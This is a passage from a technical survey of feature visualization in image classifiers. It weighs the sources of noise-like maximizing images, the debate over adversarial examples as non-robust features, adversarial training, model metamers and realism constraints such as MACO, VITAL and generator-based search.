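The gradient that produces the checkerboard is correct, and the activation really is more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours. This uneven sensitivity comes from the network's architecture, and the search makes it visible by following the gradient for hundreds of steps. Olah and colleagues say that they do not fully understand the noise. Zhu and Cangelosi add that networks can use fine textures and other high-frequency features that people do not recognize. Some of the noise may therefore reflect training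 as well as architecture.

### What blur, jitter and Fourier coordinates do

The simplest remedies penalize fine detail. A total variation penalty subtracts a multiple of the differences between neighbouring pixels from the quantity the search maximizes. Blurring the image slightly after each step also works, because blur weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones. Both methods also weaken real edges. A bilateral filter reduces this problem because it smooths an image while preserving its edges.

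Jitter shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each step. A pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next becomes its own negative when shifted by one pixel, so a step that strengthens it at one position weakens it at the next. Small shifts disrupt an eye or a wheel much less. *Feature Visualization* combines shifts of up to 16 pixels with rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5%.

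These restrictions can lower the confidence the search reaches. When Nguyen and colleagues added an L2 penalty to their gradient ascent, the images became more recognizable and the average confidence fell to 98.6%. With stronger blurring and a smaller step size, many classes never reached 99% confidence, although some of the images were clearer.

Fourier parameterization works differently, because it does not forbid or penalize any image. It describes the image as a sum of waves and searches over the strengths of the waves instead of the pixel values. To see what this changes, let z be the list of wave strengths and x = Az the image, where the matrix A turns waves into pixels. If g is the gradient with respect to the pixels, the gradient with respect to z is Aᵀg. A step of size ε therefore changes the image by

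Δx = ε A Aᵀ g

instead of by εg. The effect depends on how A scales the waves. In natural images, the strength of a wave falls roughly in proportion to its frequency f, so Olah and colleagues scale the waves to even this out. If A multiplies each wave by 1/f, the step along that wave shrinks by 1/f². Detail with 100 cycles across the image then changes 10,000 times more slowly than a pattern with one cycle. The search can still produce noise, but only if the gradient keeps pushing in that direction for a long time.

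Without the frequency scaling, the change of coordinates would affect only the step size of plain gradient ascent, because the standard Fourier transform just rotates the coordinate system, up to a constant factor, and A Aᵀ is then a multiple of the identity. This undermines Zhu and Cangelosi's explanation that searching in the Fourier domain inherently suppresses high-frequency artifacts, since the algorithm they give uses plain gradient ascent with no frequency scaling. Their algorithm also applies random shifts, rotations and rescaling at every step, and these may be responsible for much of the improvement.

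Their results do show that the recipe works on three convolutional networks (MobileNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2) and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. For the "ladybug" score, all four networks gave red and black spotted patterns, and for "pineapple" they gave yellow-green clusters. MobileNet's images tended to repeat the same motif many times, while the transformer's were more diffuse and lacked clear boundaries.

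*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether scaled coordinates only speed up the search or also lead it to different maxima. Its images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the search was slow and had not converged. But even without any other restrictions, scaled coordinates still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. The paper's abstract is more optimistic, stating that optimization problems with standard solutions often limit the quality of visualizations.

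### Natural-looking images without a generator

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) provides stronger evidence that the search matters. Fort and Whitaker used CLIP, a family of networks that convert images and captions into lists of 512 numbers, called embeddings, so that an image and a matching caption have similar embeddings. They searched for images whose embedding was as similar as possible to that of a caption such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". This similarity is a single number computed from the image, so gradient ascent can raise it just as it raises a neuron's activation.

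Instead of adjusting pixels directly, they adjusted a stack of images Pᵣ with resolutions r from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224. To obtain the final image I, they enlarged all of these to full size and added them together:

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ)).

The tanh function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The search ran for only 100 steps. At each step, it averaged the gradients from three CLIP models and 32 copies of the image, each with random noise and a shift of up to 56 pixels.

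Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the search. Adjusting the pixels directly gave adversarial-looking patterns. Adding the random shifts, the noise and the extra models gave some structure but no coherent picture. Adding the stack of resolutions as well gave natural-looking scenes, whose power fell with frequency at about the rate typical of photographs. They report that the search needs both the stack and the random changes, but only one of the three CLIP models.

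The stack can still produce noise, since its finest layer alone could produce almost any image. Like scaled Fourier coordinates, it changes only the size of the steps. The gradient for the 1-by-1 image sums the gradients of all 50,176 pixels, so the overall colour can change quickly, while each fine detail depends on a few pixels and changes slowly. MACO, a different approach, does remove images from the search by fixing the strength of every frequency at its level in natural images.

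Some of the realism came from extra instructions. For one gallery of images, Fort and Whitaker pushed the search towards a caption about high-quality computer rendering and away from captions about multiple exposures and optical character recognition. They needed the character recognition caption because the search otherwise tended to write the requested content as text in the image. They also found that some CLIP models produced poor images for no obvious reason.

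Their experiments suggest that strided convolution and pooling cannot fully explain the noise. Direct pixel search also produced adversarial-looking patterns on the three CLIP models, which were vision transformers with non-overlapping image patches and no max pooling.

The noise depends on both the network and the search. The network determines which images get a high score, and the search determines which of those we see. CLIP gives high scores both to pictures of a volcano and to noise-like patterns, as Fort and Whitaker acknowledge, so a search could return either.

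Fort and Whitaker suggest that adversarial examples may be a symptom of searches that ignore the structure of natural images, rather than a fundamental limitation of classifiers. This is reasonable as advice on visualization but much weaker as a claim about security, because an attacker can use the search that produces adversarial examples.

### Comparing visualizations with photographs, layer by layer

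A picture that people recognize may still affect the network differently from a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations are misleading while its behaviour on photographs barely changes. They then tested whether something similar happens in an unaltered network.

They used the class outputs of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, because a class label tells us what each output should respond to. For each of 10 random classes, they made 10 visualizations with the standard method from *Feature Visualization*. That method includes random shifts, rotations and rescaling, which kept the images from being raw noise, so the check applies to mildly constrained visualizations. The result for a completely unconstrained search could well be worse.

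Geirhos and colleagues ran two images through the network and recorded all the activations in a given layer. They ranked each image's activations from lowest to highest and calculated how well the two rankings agreed (the Spearman correlation). They did this for three kinds of pairs:

- two photographs of the same class, such as two cats
- two photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an airplane
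- a photograph and a visualization of the same class

If the average correlations are s_same, s_diff and s_vis, the normalized similarity is

(s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

A value of 1 means that visualizations resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble each other. A value of 0 means that they resemble those photographs no more than photographs of a different class do. For instance, if the correlation is 0.5 between photographs of the same class, 0.3 between photographs of different classes, and 0.34 between visualizations and photographs of their class, the result is 0.2.

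The normalized similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation led to the same conclusion. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in early layers, which respond to edges and textures. But they argue that it should resemble photographs in the middle and later layers, where units respond to object parts and complex concepts. They conclude that the visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images, and recommend using them to generate hypotheses but not to confirm those hypotheses.

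Comparing everything would have taken about 1,800 years, so a sample was necessary. It included only photographs that the network classified correctly. The normalization also magnifies small differences when s_same and s_diff are close together. Geirhos and colleagues excluded the few layers where the gap was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve across neighbouring layers, so the general trend is more reliable than the value for any one layer.

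### How convincing is the check?

One objection is that a strong stimulus need not resemble a typical one. Hubel and Wiesel's bars of light looked little like a cat's normal surroundings, but they revealed what the recorded cell responded to. A photograph of an airplane usually includes sky or a runway, which activate many units that may have little to do with the airplane score, so a visualization that leaves out the background could be more informative.

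The check cannot show whether this happened, because it counts every unit in the layer equally. Suppose only 20 of a layer's 1,000 units affect the airplane score, and a visualization activates those 20 exactly as a photograph does. If the other 980 activations are unrelated between the two images, the overall correlation will still be close to zero. Geirhos and colleagues define a path as a chain of units leading to the neuron under study, but their correlation includes units outside those paths. A better test would weight each unit by its effect on the class score.

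Any unusual image might fail this test, not just a visualization. Geirhos and colleagues checked this by recalculating the two photograph baselines with ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, and NINCO, which contains only classes that are not in ImageNet. Except in the last few layers, same-class photographs from these collections were still much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, so an ordinary change of dataset is an unlikely explanation. However, the new baselines compare unfamiliar photographs with each other, not with ordinary ImageNet photographs. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be closer to the original test, since a drawing also leaves out much of what a photograph contains.

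A visualization could also pass the check without being accurate. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the cow is irrelevant to the unit. Strong realism constraints could therefore improve a visualization's result on the check without improving the explanation. The experiment covers only one network, and Geirhos and colleagues say that others might give different results.

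### What can a maximum reveal about a neuron?

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualization is guaranteed to be informative. They model a neuron as a function f that assigns an activation to every permitted image. A perfect visualization gives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. The test is whether someone with this information can predict the activation of a new image.

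Someone who knows only the highest and lowest activations can guess the midpoint and be wrong by at most half the range. They prove that no way of predicting activations guarantees a smaller error, even if we know that the function is a neural network, is piecewise linear, or always rises with its inputs. For every such function, there is another with the same visualization for which the worst error is at least half the range. They also prove that we cannot even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

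The proof uses simple functions. For example, a neuron with a single input between 0 and 1 might stay near its minimum activation until the input reaches 0.5 and then climb steeply. Or it might climb steeply first and stay near its maximum from 0.5 onwards. Both activations are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, but at 0.5 they are near opposite ends of the range.

Even a linear neuron can be ambiguous if it has more than one input, because the images that maximize and minimize its sum depend only on the signs of its weights, not their sizes. The two-pixel neuron from earlier computes the weighted sum 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1. Its maximum is 3, at (1, 0), and its minimum is −3, at (0, 1). A neuron that computes 2x₁ − 4x₂ + 1 has the same maximum and minimum at the same points. But when both pixels are fully on, the first neuron's sum is 1 and the second's is −1.

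In this case, a search with a hand-built constraint gives more information about the neuron than an unconstrained one. With Simonyan and colleagues' L2 penalty, the best image for a linear score is w/(2λ), if the permitted range includes it. The images for the two neurons would then be proportional to (4, −2) and (2, −4), which are easy to tell apart. Geirhos and colleagues likewise note that regularization could make linear functions predictable.

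The theorems describe the worst case and don't establish how often, in practice, training produces neurons that a visualization would misrepresent. Geirhos and colleagues consider this an open problem, although they stress that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. The same reasoning applies to photographs, since two neurons can share their top photographs and respond differently to other images. The theorems are therefore no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images, or realistic synthetic images to noise.

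If simple functions are easier to understand from their maxima, people should find neurons that are closer to linear easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units, using existing data on how well people could tell strongly activating images from weakly activating ones. They measured how much the gradient changed direction during a search that started from a natural image. Units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps were somewhat easier to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle of the turn and people's scores. A broader measure, the distance between the search path and a straight line, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues treat the evidence as preliminary.

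## Do adversarial-looking inputs show something the network really uses?

Some adversarial-looking inputs do show something the network really uses. Networks trained only on adversarially altered images with wrong labels classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs. But an attacker can also construct alterations that fool one network and contain no such patterns. The evidence is less direct for noise-like images found by a search that starts far from any photograph. Other networks often cannot recognize these images, which suggests that much of the noise is specific to the network used in the search.

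### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial examples result from this. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

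E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an attacker has made the worst change δ from a permitted set Δ, such as all changes too small to see:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. For example, a feature might have E[y · f(x)] = 0.5. If an attacker can lower y · f(x) by 0.2 on every image, the average is still 0.3 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 2, the average falls to −1.5, so the feature points to the wrong class on average and is non-robust.

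Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, works out what makes a linear feature fragile. Such a feature has the form f(x) = a·x/σ, where a is a list of pixel weights and σ is the standard deviation of a·x over the data. If the attacker's change has an L2 size (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) of at most ε, then

robust usefulness = E[y · f(x)] − ε‖a‖/σ.

A pattern is fragile if it hardly varies in real images, because a tiny change can then cover its whole natural range. Fine detail varies less than coarse structure in photographs, so it is more fragile. Goh found this for photographs of trucks and frogs, but each fine pattern predicted the label poorly on its own. He obtained a feature that was both useful and fragile by adding many of them together. For instance, 100 patterns that each have a correlation of 0.1 with the label, and are otherwise independent,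 add up to one with a correlation of about 0.7.

Goh also points out a flaw in the definition of a useful non-robust feature. A mix of a robust, useful pattern and a fragile, useless one can meet the definition even though the fragile part predicts nothing. We therefore need an experiment to find out whether fragile patterns predict anything on their own.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

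Ilyas and colleagues ran such an experiment on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of the ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs and birds:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original photographs.
2. Pick a target class for each training photograph, and alter the photograph slightly so that the classifier assigns it to that class.
3. Give the altered photograph the target class as its label.
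4. Train a new network on these images alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

They chose each target label either at random, so a dog could get any label, or by a fixed rule based on the true class, so every dog might be labelled "frog". The alterations to the CIFAR-10 images had an L2 size of 0.5, which is about two brightness levels out of 255 for each colour value if spread evenly over the image. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

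Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. The new networks had these accuracies on ordinary test photographs:

| Training images | Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Ilyas and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet | Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
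| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is the lower of the two but more convincing, because learning from anything visible in those training images would lead the network to wrong answers. If every training image labelled "frog" was a slightly altered dog, the new network never saw a correctly labelled frog and could only have learned to recognize frogs from the alterations. The alterations that made the original classifier answer "frog" must therefore contain something that is also more common in real frogs than in other photographs. This means a network can use patterns that look like faint noise to a person.

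Ilyas and colleagues conclude that visualization methods that favour natural-looking results hide patterns that are predictive for the network. They argue that as long as a network relies on such patterns, we cannot expect an explanation of it to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Their experiment does not establish this for noise-like images, because it used tiny alterations of photographs, whereas the noise-like "bell pepper" came from a much longer search and looks nothing like a photograph. The experiment also tested whole classifiers rather than individual neurons.

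### Some alterations generalize and others do not

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019), one of several replies published in the online journal *Distill*, treats the experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Wallace trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalized to the original test set. The original team's explanation is that errors reveal what a model has learned. For example, a moderately accurate model might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that error would learn the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs.

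Successful learning from errors does not prove that the useful pattern is invisible to people, because the slight alterations might have contained faint traces of visible patterns, such as the colour green. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with ten simple linear features that he could prove to be robust. A linear classifier restricted to these features and trained on the random-target images reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test photographs. The total to compare this with is 63.3%, so robust features could account for more than a third of the accuracy. (Goh uses 88%, which is the figure for Restricted ImageNet.) Goh notes that more complex features might account for more. On the fixed-target images, the same test gave 6.81%, which is below chance. Faint visible patterns are therefore a serious problem for the random-target result, but apparently not for the fixed-target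 one.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the result also depends on how the attacker searches. He looked for alterations that fooled one network f without fooling ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, trained on the same task from different random starts. The search minimized

L(f, x, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true class),

where L is the loss, which is low when a network confidently gives the stated class. These alterations still fooled f 98.6% of the time, but they made a freshly trained network give the target class only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary alterations of the same size, the figure was 52.1%.

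Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment. The new network classified 23.7% of test photographs correctly with ordinary alterations, but only 2.5% with his. With his alterations, it had learned from the visible content instead, and gave 75.9% of the test photographs the wrong label assigned to their class in training. The original network had responded strongly to both kinds of alterations, but only the ordinary ones helped the new network classify test photographs correctly.

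Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile patterns. He generated nearly all-black and nearly all-white images with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear rule separates the two kinds even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9, on a scale from −1 to 1. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. If he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so the fragility came from memorizing the wrong labels.

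In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied for the original team that they had claimed useful non-robust features exist, so fixing bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples. They had not meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They also distinguished sensitivity from reliance. A network is sensitive to a pattern if adding it changes the output, but it may not rely on that pattern to classify real images. The exchange in *Distill* ruled out the assumption that every adversarial alteration shows what a network relies on. It did not undermine the fixed-target experiment, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also concludes.

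### How often do attacks use patterns from the data?

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common the two kinds of alteration are. For each network they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starts. They measured how much an alteration changed the copies' average output, then divided that change by the typical difference in output between real photographs of the two classes. A value of 1 means the copies respond as if the photograph had changed class. A value near 0 means they hardly respond, which Crawford and colleagues take as the sign of a bug in the attacked network.

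For a normally trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.10 fell sharply as the attacker made larger changes:

| Largest change per colour value | Attacks with a value below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

The smallest successful alterations were therefore mostly bugs, while nearly all of the larger ones also affected the copies. An unconstrained search makes even larger changes, so if this trend continued, its results would draw mainly on patterns that several networks share. But the attacks that showed this trend all started from photographs, so it may not hold for a search that starts from random pixels.

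After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label, compared with 3.9% of images built with Nakkiran's method. The network was trained on images with the same kinds of changes, which may have made the difference larger. Even so, the result suggests that random shifts and rotations during feature visualization remove many of a network's individual quirks but leave patterns from the data, including those that people cannot recognize.

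Crawford and colleagues' measure counts a pattern as a bug if the network's four copies did not learn it, even when the network itself really uses it. This limitation matters little for a general theory of adversarial examples, but it matters for someone who wants to understand that particular network.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, extended the original claim by running the random-target experiment on five collections of small medical images. The new network reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%. They didn't run a fixed-target version of the experiment, so faint visible patterns may account for some of this accuracy. They also trained networks to resist tiny changes, which discourages reliance on non-robust features. This lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 88.6% to 76.1%, but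 raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% on slides with added noise, blur and other distortions. Non-robust features thus seem to help under familiar conditions but fail when the images change.

*Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead standard networks even on unaltered images. It identifies a set of ordinary test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones. If non-robust features cause the standard networks' extra errors, those networks respond to these patterns in real images even when doing so hurts their accuracy. The paper also describes a 2023 argument that non-robust features help only networks trained on labels, which would make them real patterns with a narrow use. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than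 it has neurons and the features interfere with each other. If that is right, a change to the input could raise a neuron's activation through this interference, without matching any pattern in the data.

### Networks trained to resist tiny changes

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the version that the network currently handles worst, within a small allowed distance. Instead of minimizing the ordinary loss L, it looks for the weights θ that minimize

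E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks with normally trained ones. They maximized individual neurons in the penultimate layer by gradient ascent, without blurring, random shifts or smoothness penalties. For the normal network, the search easily raised the activation, but the images usually looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image. For the adversarially trained network, the same search produced recognizable features. Maximizing a given neuron produced the same concept from different starting images, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most. Engstrom and colleagues presented only example images as evidence and did not test whether people could identify what was in them.

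The two networks had the same architecture and were searched in the same way. Only their training differed, so the noise must depend partly on what the network has learned. This complements Fort and Whitaker's experiments, which kept the network the same and obtained natural-looking images by changing the search.

The recognizable images are weak evidence about a normally trained network, though, because adversarial training changes which patterns a network uses. It penalizes the network for relying on fragile patterns, so a clear image may show only that those patterns no longer matter. The two networks' neurons also may not correspond. Someone who wants to know why a normal classifier makes mistakes cannot simply train a robust one and study it instead. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a human prior on what the network learns. In effect, it moves the realism constraint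 from the search into the training. Their images may reflect the network they come from more faithfully than images made with an added constraint, but that network differs from the normally trained one.

They also altered one photograph until its penultimate-layer activations nearly matched those of a second photograph. With the normal network, the altered photograph still looked almost exactly like the original. With the adversarially trained network, a close match required a much larger change, and the result looked like the second photograph. But a network that is robust to tiny changes can still be insensitive to large ones, as the Level Set Traversal experiments showed for class outputs.

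### Metamers: what the network treats as the same

Engstrom and colleagues judged such matches by eye, whereas Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested them with human participants in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded the activations that a natural image produced at one stage of a network, then used gradient descent to change the pixels of a white-noise image until it produced nearly the same activations. They accepted the result, called a model metamer, only if the match was far closer than that between random pairs of natural images and the network gave both images the same class. In these networks, each stage depends only on the stages before it, so a match at one stage carries over to all later stages.

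Participants sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For ten normally trained image networks, people recognized metamers from early stages well, but recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones. The networks still classified the metamers as accurately as the original images. Two speech-recognition networks gave similar results when people identified spoken words. People also could not recognize late-stage metamers from networks trained without labels.

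Feather and colleagues then showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The others generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers from a normally trained ResNet-50. Across all the image networks and stages, people and other networks had trouble recognizing largely the same metamers. Ordinary adversarial alterations, by contrast, often fool other networks too. Late-stage metamers therefore seem to consist largely of details that affect only one network or none.

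Like the linear neurons described earlier, a linear layer can have many input directions that don't affect its output. The gradient has no component in those directions, so gradient descent leaves any noise there unchanged. Because this noise has no effect on the output, it isn't a hidden signal that the network uses. A metamer can therefore produce the same response as a photograph and still look like noise.

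How a network is trained also affects how recognizable its metamers are, so leftover noise cannot be the whole explanation. Both people and other networks recognized metamers from adversarially trained networks better, and the improvement for people was significant, although metamers from late stages were not fully recognizable. Training on random image changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not help. Feather and colleagues conclude from the other networks' improved recognition that adversarial training removes some of a network's idiosyncratic invariances, which are differences between images that it ignores but other networks don't. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search for a normal network's metamers also helped, but less than adversarial training.

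Robustness itself does not seem to explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, more robust ones did not have significantly more recognizable metamers. Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust versions of AlexNet. One began with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex, and the other reduced aliasing, the false patterns that arise when a network shrinks an image without smoothing it first. The version with less aliasing had much more recognizable metamers, mainly at intermediate stages. This supports the suggestion in *Feature Visualization* that shrinking operations cause part of the noise.

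### A test for use

We can test whether a neuron really uses a pattern by checking whether the pattern occurs in real data and whether removing it there changes the neuron's activation. This test doesn't depend on whether people can see the pattern or whether it predicts a label. A network may respond to a pattern in ordinary photographs that doesn't help predict the label, and the relabelling experiment would probably miss it.

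For a linear neuron with weights w, both parts come down to a short calculation. Let v be the pattern, scaled to length 1. The amount of the pattern in a photograph x is c = v·x, and its average over all photographs is m. To remove whatever is particular to this photograph, we reset c to the average, which changes the activation by

(w·v)(m − c).

The typical change is therefore the neuron's sensitivity to the pattern, |w·v|, multiplied by how much the pattern varies in real photographs. With invented numbers, a non-robust feature and a noise pattern might compare as follows:

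| Pattern | Sensitivity | Typical variation in photographs | Typical change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust feature | 50 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Noise pattern | 200 | 0.001 | 0.2 |

Gradient ascent depends only on the neuron's sensitivity to each pattern, so it adds four times as much of the noise pattern as of the non-robust feature. But in ordinary photographs, the non-robust feature matters 25 times as much as the noise pattern. An unconstrained search can therefore produce images in which the most prominent patterns are the ones the neuron uses least.

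To test whether a deep network uses a pattern seen in adversarial-looking inputs, we would have to edit that pattern in real photographs and measure how the network's response changes. An edit can make a photograph unnatural, so it would be better to set the pattern's strength to its level in another photograph than to delete it. The effect should also be larger than that of random edits of the same size.

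Non-robust features pass the first part of the test, because the fixed-target experiment is good evidence that the patterns in ordinary adversarial alterations also occur in real photographs, at least for the classifiers tested. The evidence on removal is less direct. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network used. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained normally on such images classified 42.2% of test images correctly under attacks of up to 3/255 per colour value, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original photographs. Its accuracy without attacks was lower, at 84.5% instead of 94.1%. This fits the idea that normal networks use fragile patterns to classify ordinary photographs, but removing the patterns before training produced a different network. None of these experiments removed a pattern from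 real photographs and measured the response of a single existing neuron.

A noise pattern that drives a neuron's activation beyond its range on natural images may fail the first part of the test. If the pattern does not vary in real photographs, there is nothing to remove, and the neuron does not use it on ordinary inputs, however strongly it responds to the synthetic image. Deleting the pattern from the synthetic image would lower the activation, but this would show only that the neuron is sensitive to it. The noise might also be a real pattern at many times its natural strength. It could then pass both parts of the test, and the change in activation when it is removed from real photographs would show how much it matters in them.

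## How do realism constraints work, from image statistics to generators?

A realism constraint either limits which images a search can reach or changes the objective it optimizes. MACO, one of the mildest, fixes the strength of each frequency in the image. One of the strongest restricts the search to choosing a few words of a caption, which a diffusion model then turns into a picture. Strong constraints remove more noise, but they rely on far more information about real images. Most of these methods still look for images that produce extreme activations. To see what a neuron responds to at ordinary levels, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán instead fix a range of activations and collect varied images that produce activations in that range.

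### Fixing the strength of every frequency

Scaled Fourier coordinates slow the growth of fine detail but don't prevent it. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) used them to visualize all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer, with 10 images per class. On average, the images had far more high-frequency content than photographs. Visualizations of older networks such as VGG did not have this problem.

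Their own method, MACO, makes such an excess impossible. Each of the waves that make up an image has a magnitude r (its strength) and a phase φ (where its crests fall). MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a collection of photographs and searches only over the phases:

maximize over φ: the average over τ of a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))))

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, a is the neuron's activation, and τ is a random crop with a little added noise. The magnitudes need computing only once, and there is no penalty weight to tune. At each step, the search builds the image from the current phases, crops it, runs it through the network and uses the gradient to adjust the phases.

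Fel and colleagues left phase free because people rely on it more than on magnitude to recognize objects. For example, the waves sin(x), sin(3x)/3, sin(5x)/5 and so on add up to a sharp edge at x = 0, where they all cross zero. Shifting each wave by a random amount keeps the magnitudes the same but removes the edge.

MACO still allows many unrecognizable images, such as the cloudy blotches that random phases with natural magnitudes produce. It fixes only about half of the numbers that describe an image, leaving roughly 75,000 phases free in a 224-by-224-pixel colour image. Small phase changes can also add a faint pattern. Shifting every phase by 0.01 radians changes the image by about 1% of its overall contrast, so the constraint limits adversarial patterns without excluding them.

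MACO's constraint also excludes nearly every real photograph, because hardly any photograph has exactly average magnitudes. A clear sky has less fine detail than a forest, but MACO gives both the same amount. Its images therefore have natural magnitudes but may be quite unnatural in other respects.

### Matching the activations of real images

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, drop activation maximization. They look for an image that produces, in several of the network's layers, a similar mix of activations to a set of reference images. For a class output, the references are random training photographs of that class. For a hidden neuron, they are the patches of training photographs that activate it most.

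The comparison works channel by channel. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the synthetic image, and 2, 9 and 4 in a reference photograph. VITAL sorts the reference values and assigns them by rank, so the highest synthetic value gets the highest reference value. The targets become 9, 2 and 4, and the loss is the mean squared difference:

((5 − 9)² + (1 − 2)² + (3 − 4)²) / 3 = 6.

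When there are several references, VITAL first averages their sorted lists. It then follows the gradient of the loss, with small penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels.

This discourages an image that repeats the same motif everywhere, because repetition would give some channels too many high values. But the loss doesn't depend on where in the image each activation occurs, so it cannot directly require a dog's head to be attached to its neck. Later layers help, since their units respond to larger regions. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL, like the methods they compared it with, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

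Matching everything in the references would also copy their backgrounds. If the patches that activate a beak detector often contain grass, the synthetic image would contain grass too. For hidden neurons, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its estimated contribution to the target neuron. Layer-wise relevance propagation produces this estimate by tracing the target neuron's activation back through earlier layers.

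Görgün and colleagues tested whether classifiers recognized the class images. These were the results for images made from a ResNet50:

| Method | Intended class according to the ResNet50 | Intended class according to CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled Fourier coordinates | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | not reported | 69.1% |

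MACO and the Fourier method score surprisingly low, given that both try to raise the class score. One likely reason is that they maximize it before softmax, which doesn't stop another class's score from rising even higher. DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses statistics of the network's activations, shows that a perfect result on the network itself is weak evidence that another network will recognize the image.

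VITAL's advantage comes partly from its reference images. For "zebra", it starts with photographs of zebras and copies their activation statistics, whereas MACO has only an average frequency spectrum. VITAL can summarize what the reference images have in common, but it is poorly suited to finding features that none of them contains. This limitation matters most for hidden neurons, because the reference images are already the usual evidence of what those neurons detect.

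### Searching a generator's codes

A generator can draw new pictures while still excluding most of pixel space. In 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced deep generator network activation maximization (DGN-AM) in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. CaffeNet's fc6 layer represents a photograph as a list of 4,096 numbers, and DGN-AM uses a generator G that approximately reconstructs the photograph from this list, called the code c. G was trained to match the original pixels, match the original's features in a comparison network, and fool a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish real images from generated ones.

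DGN-AM then looks for the code that maximizes

a(G(c)) − λ‖c‖, with λ = 0.005.

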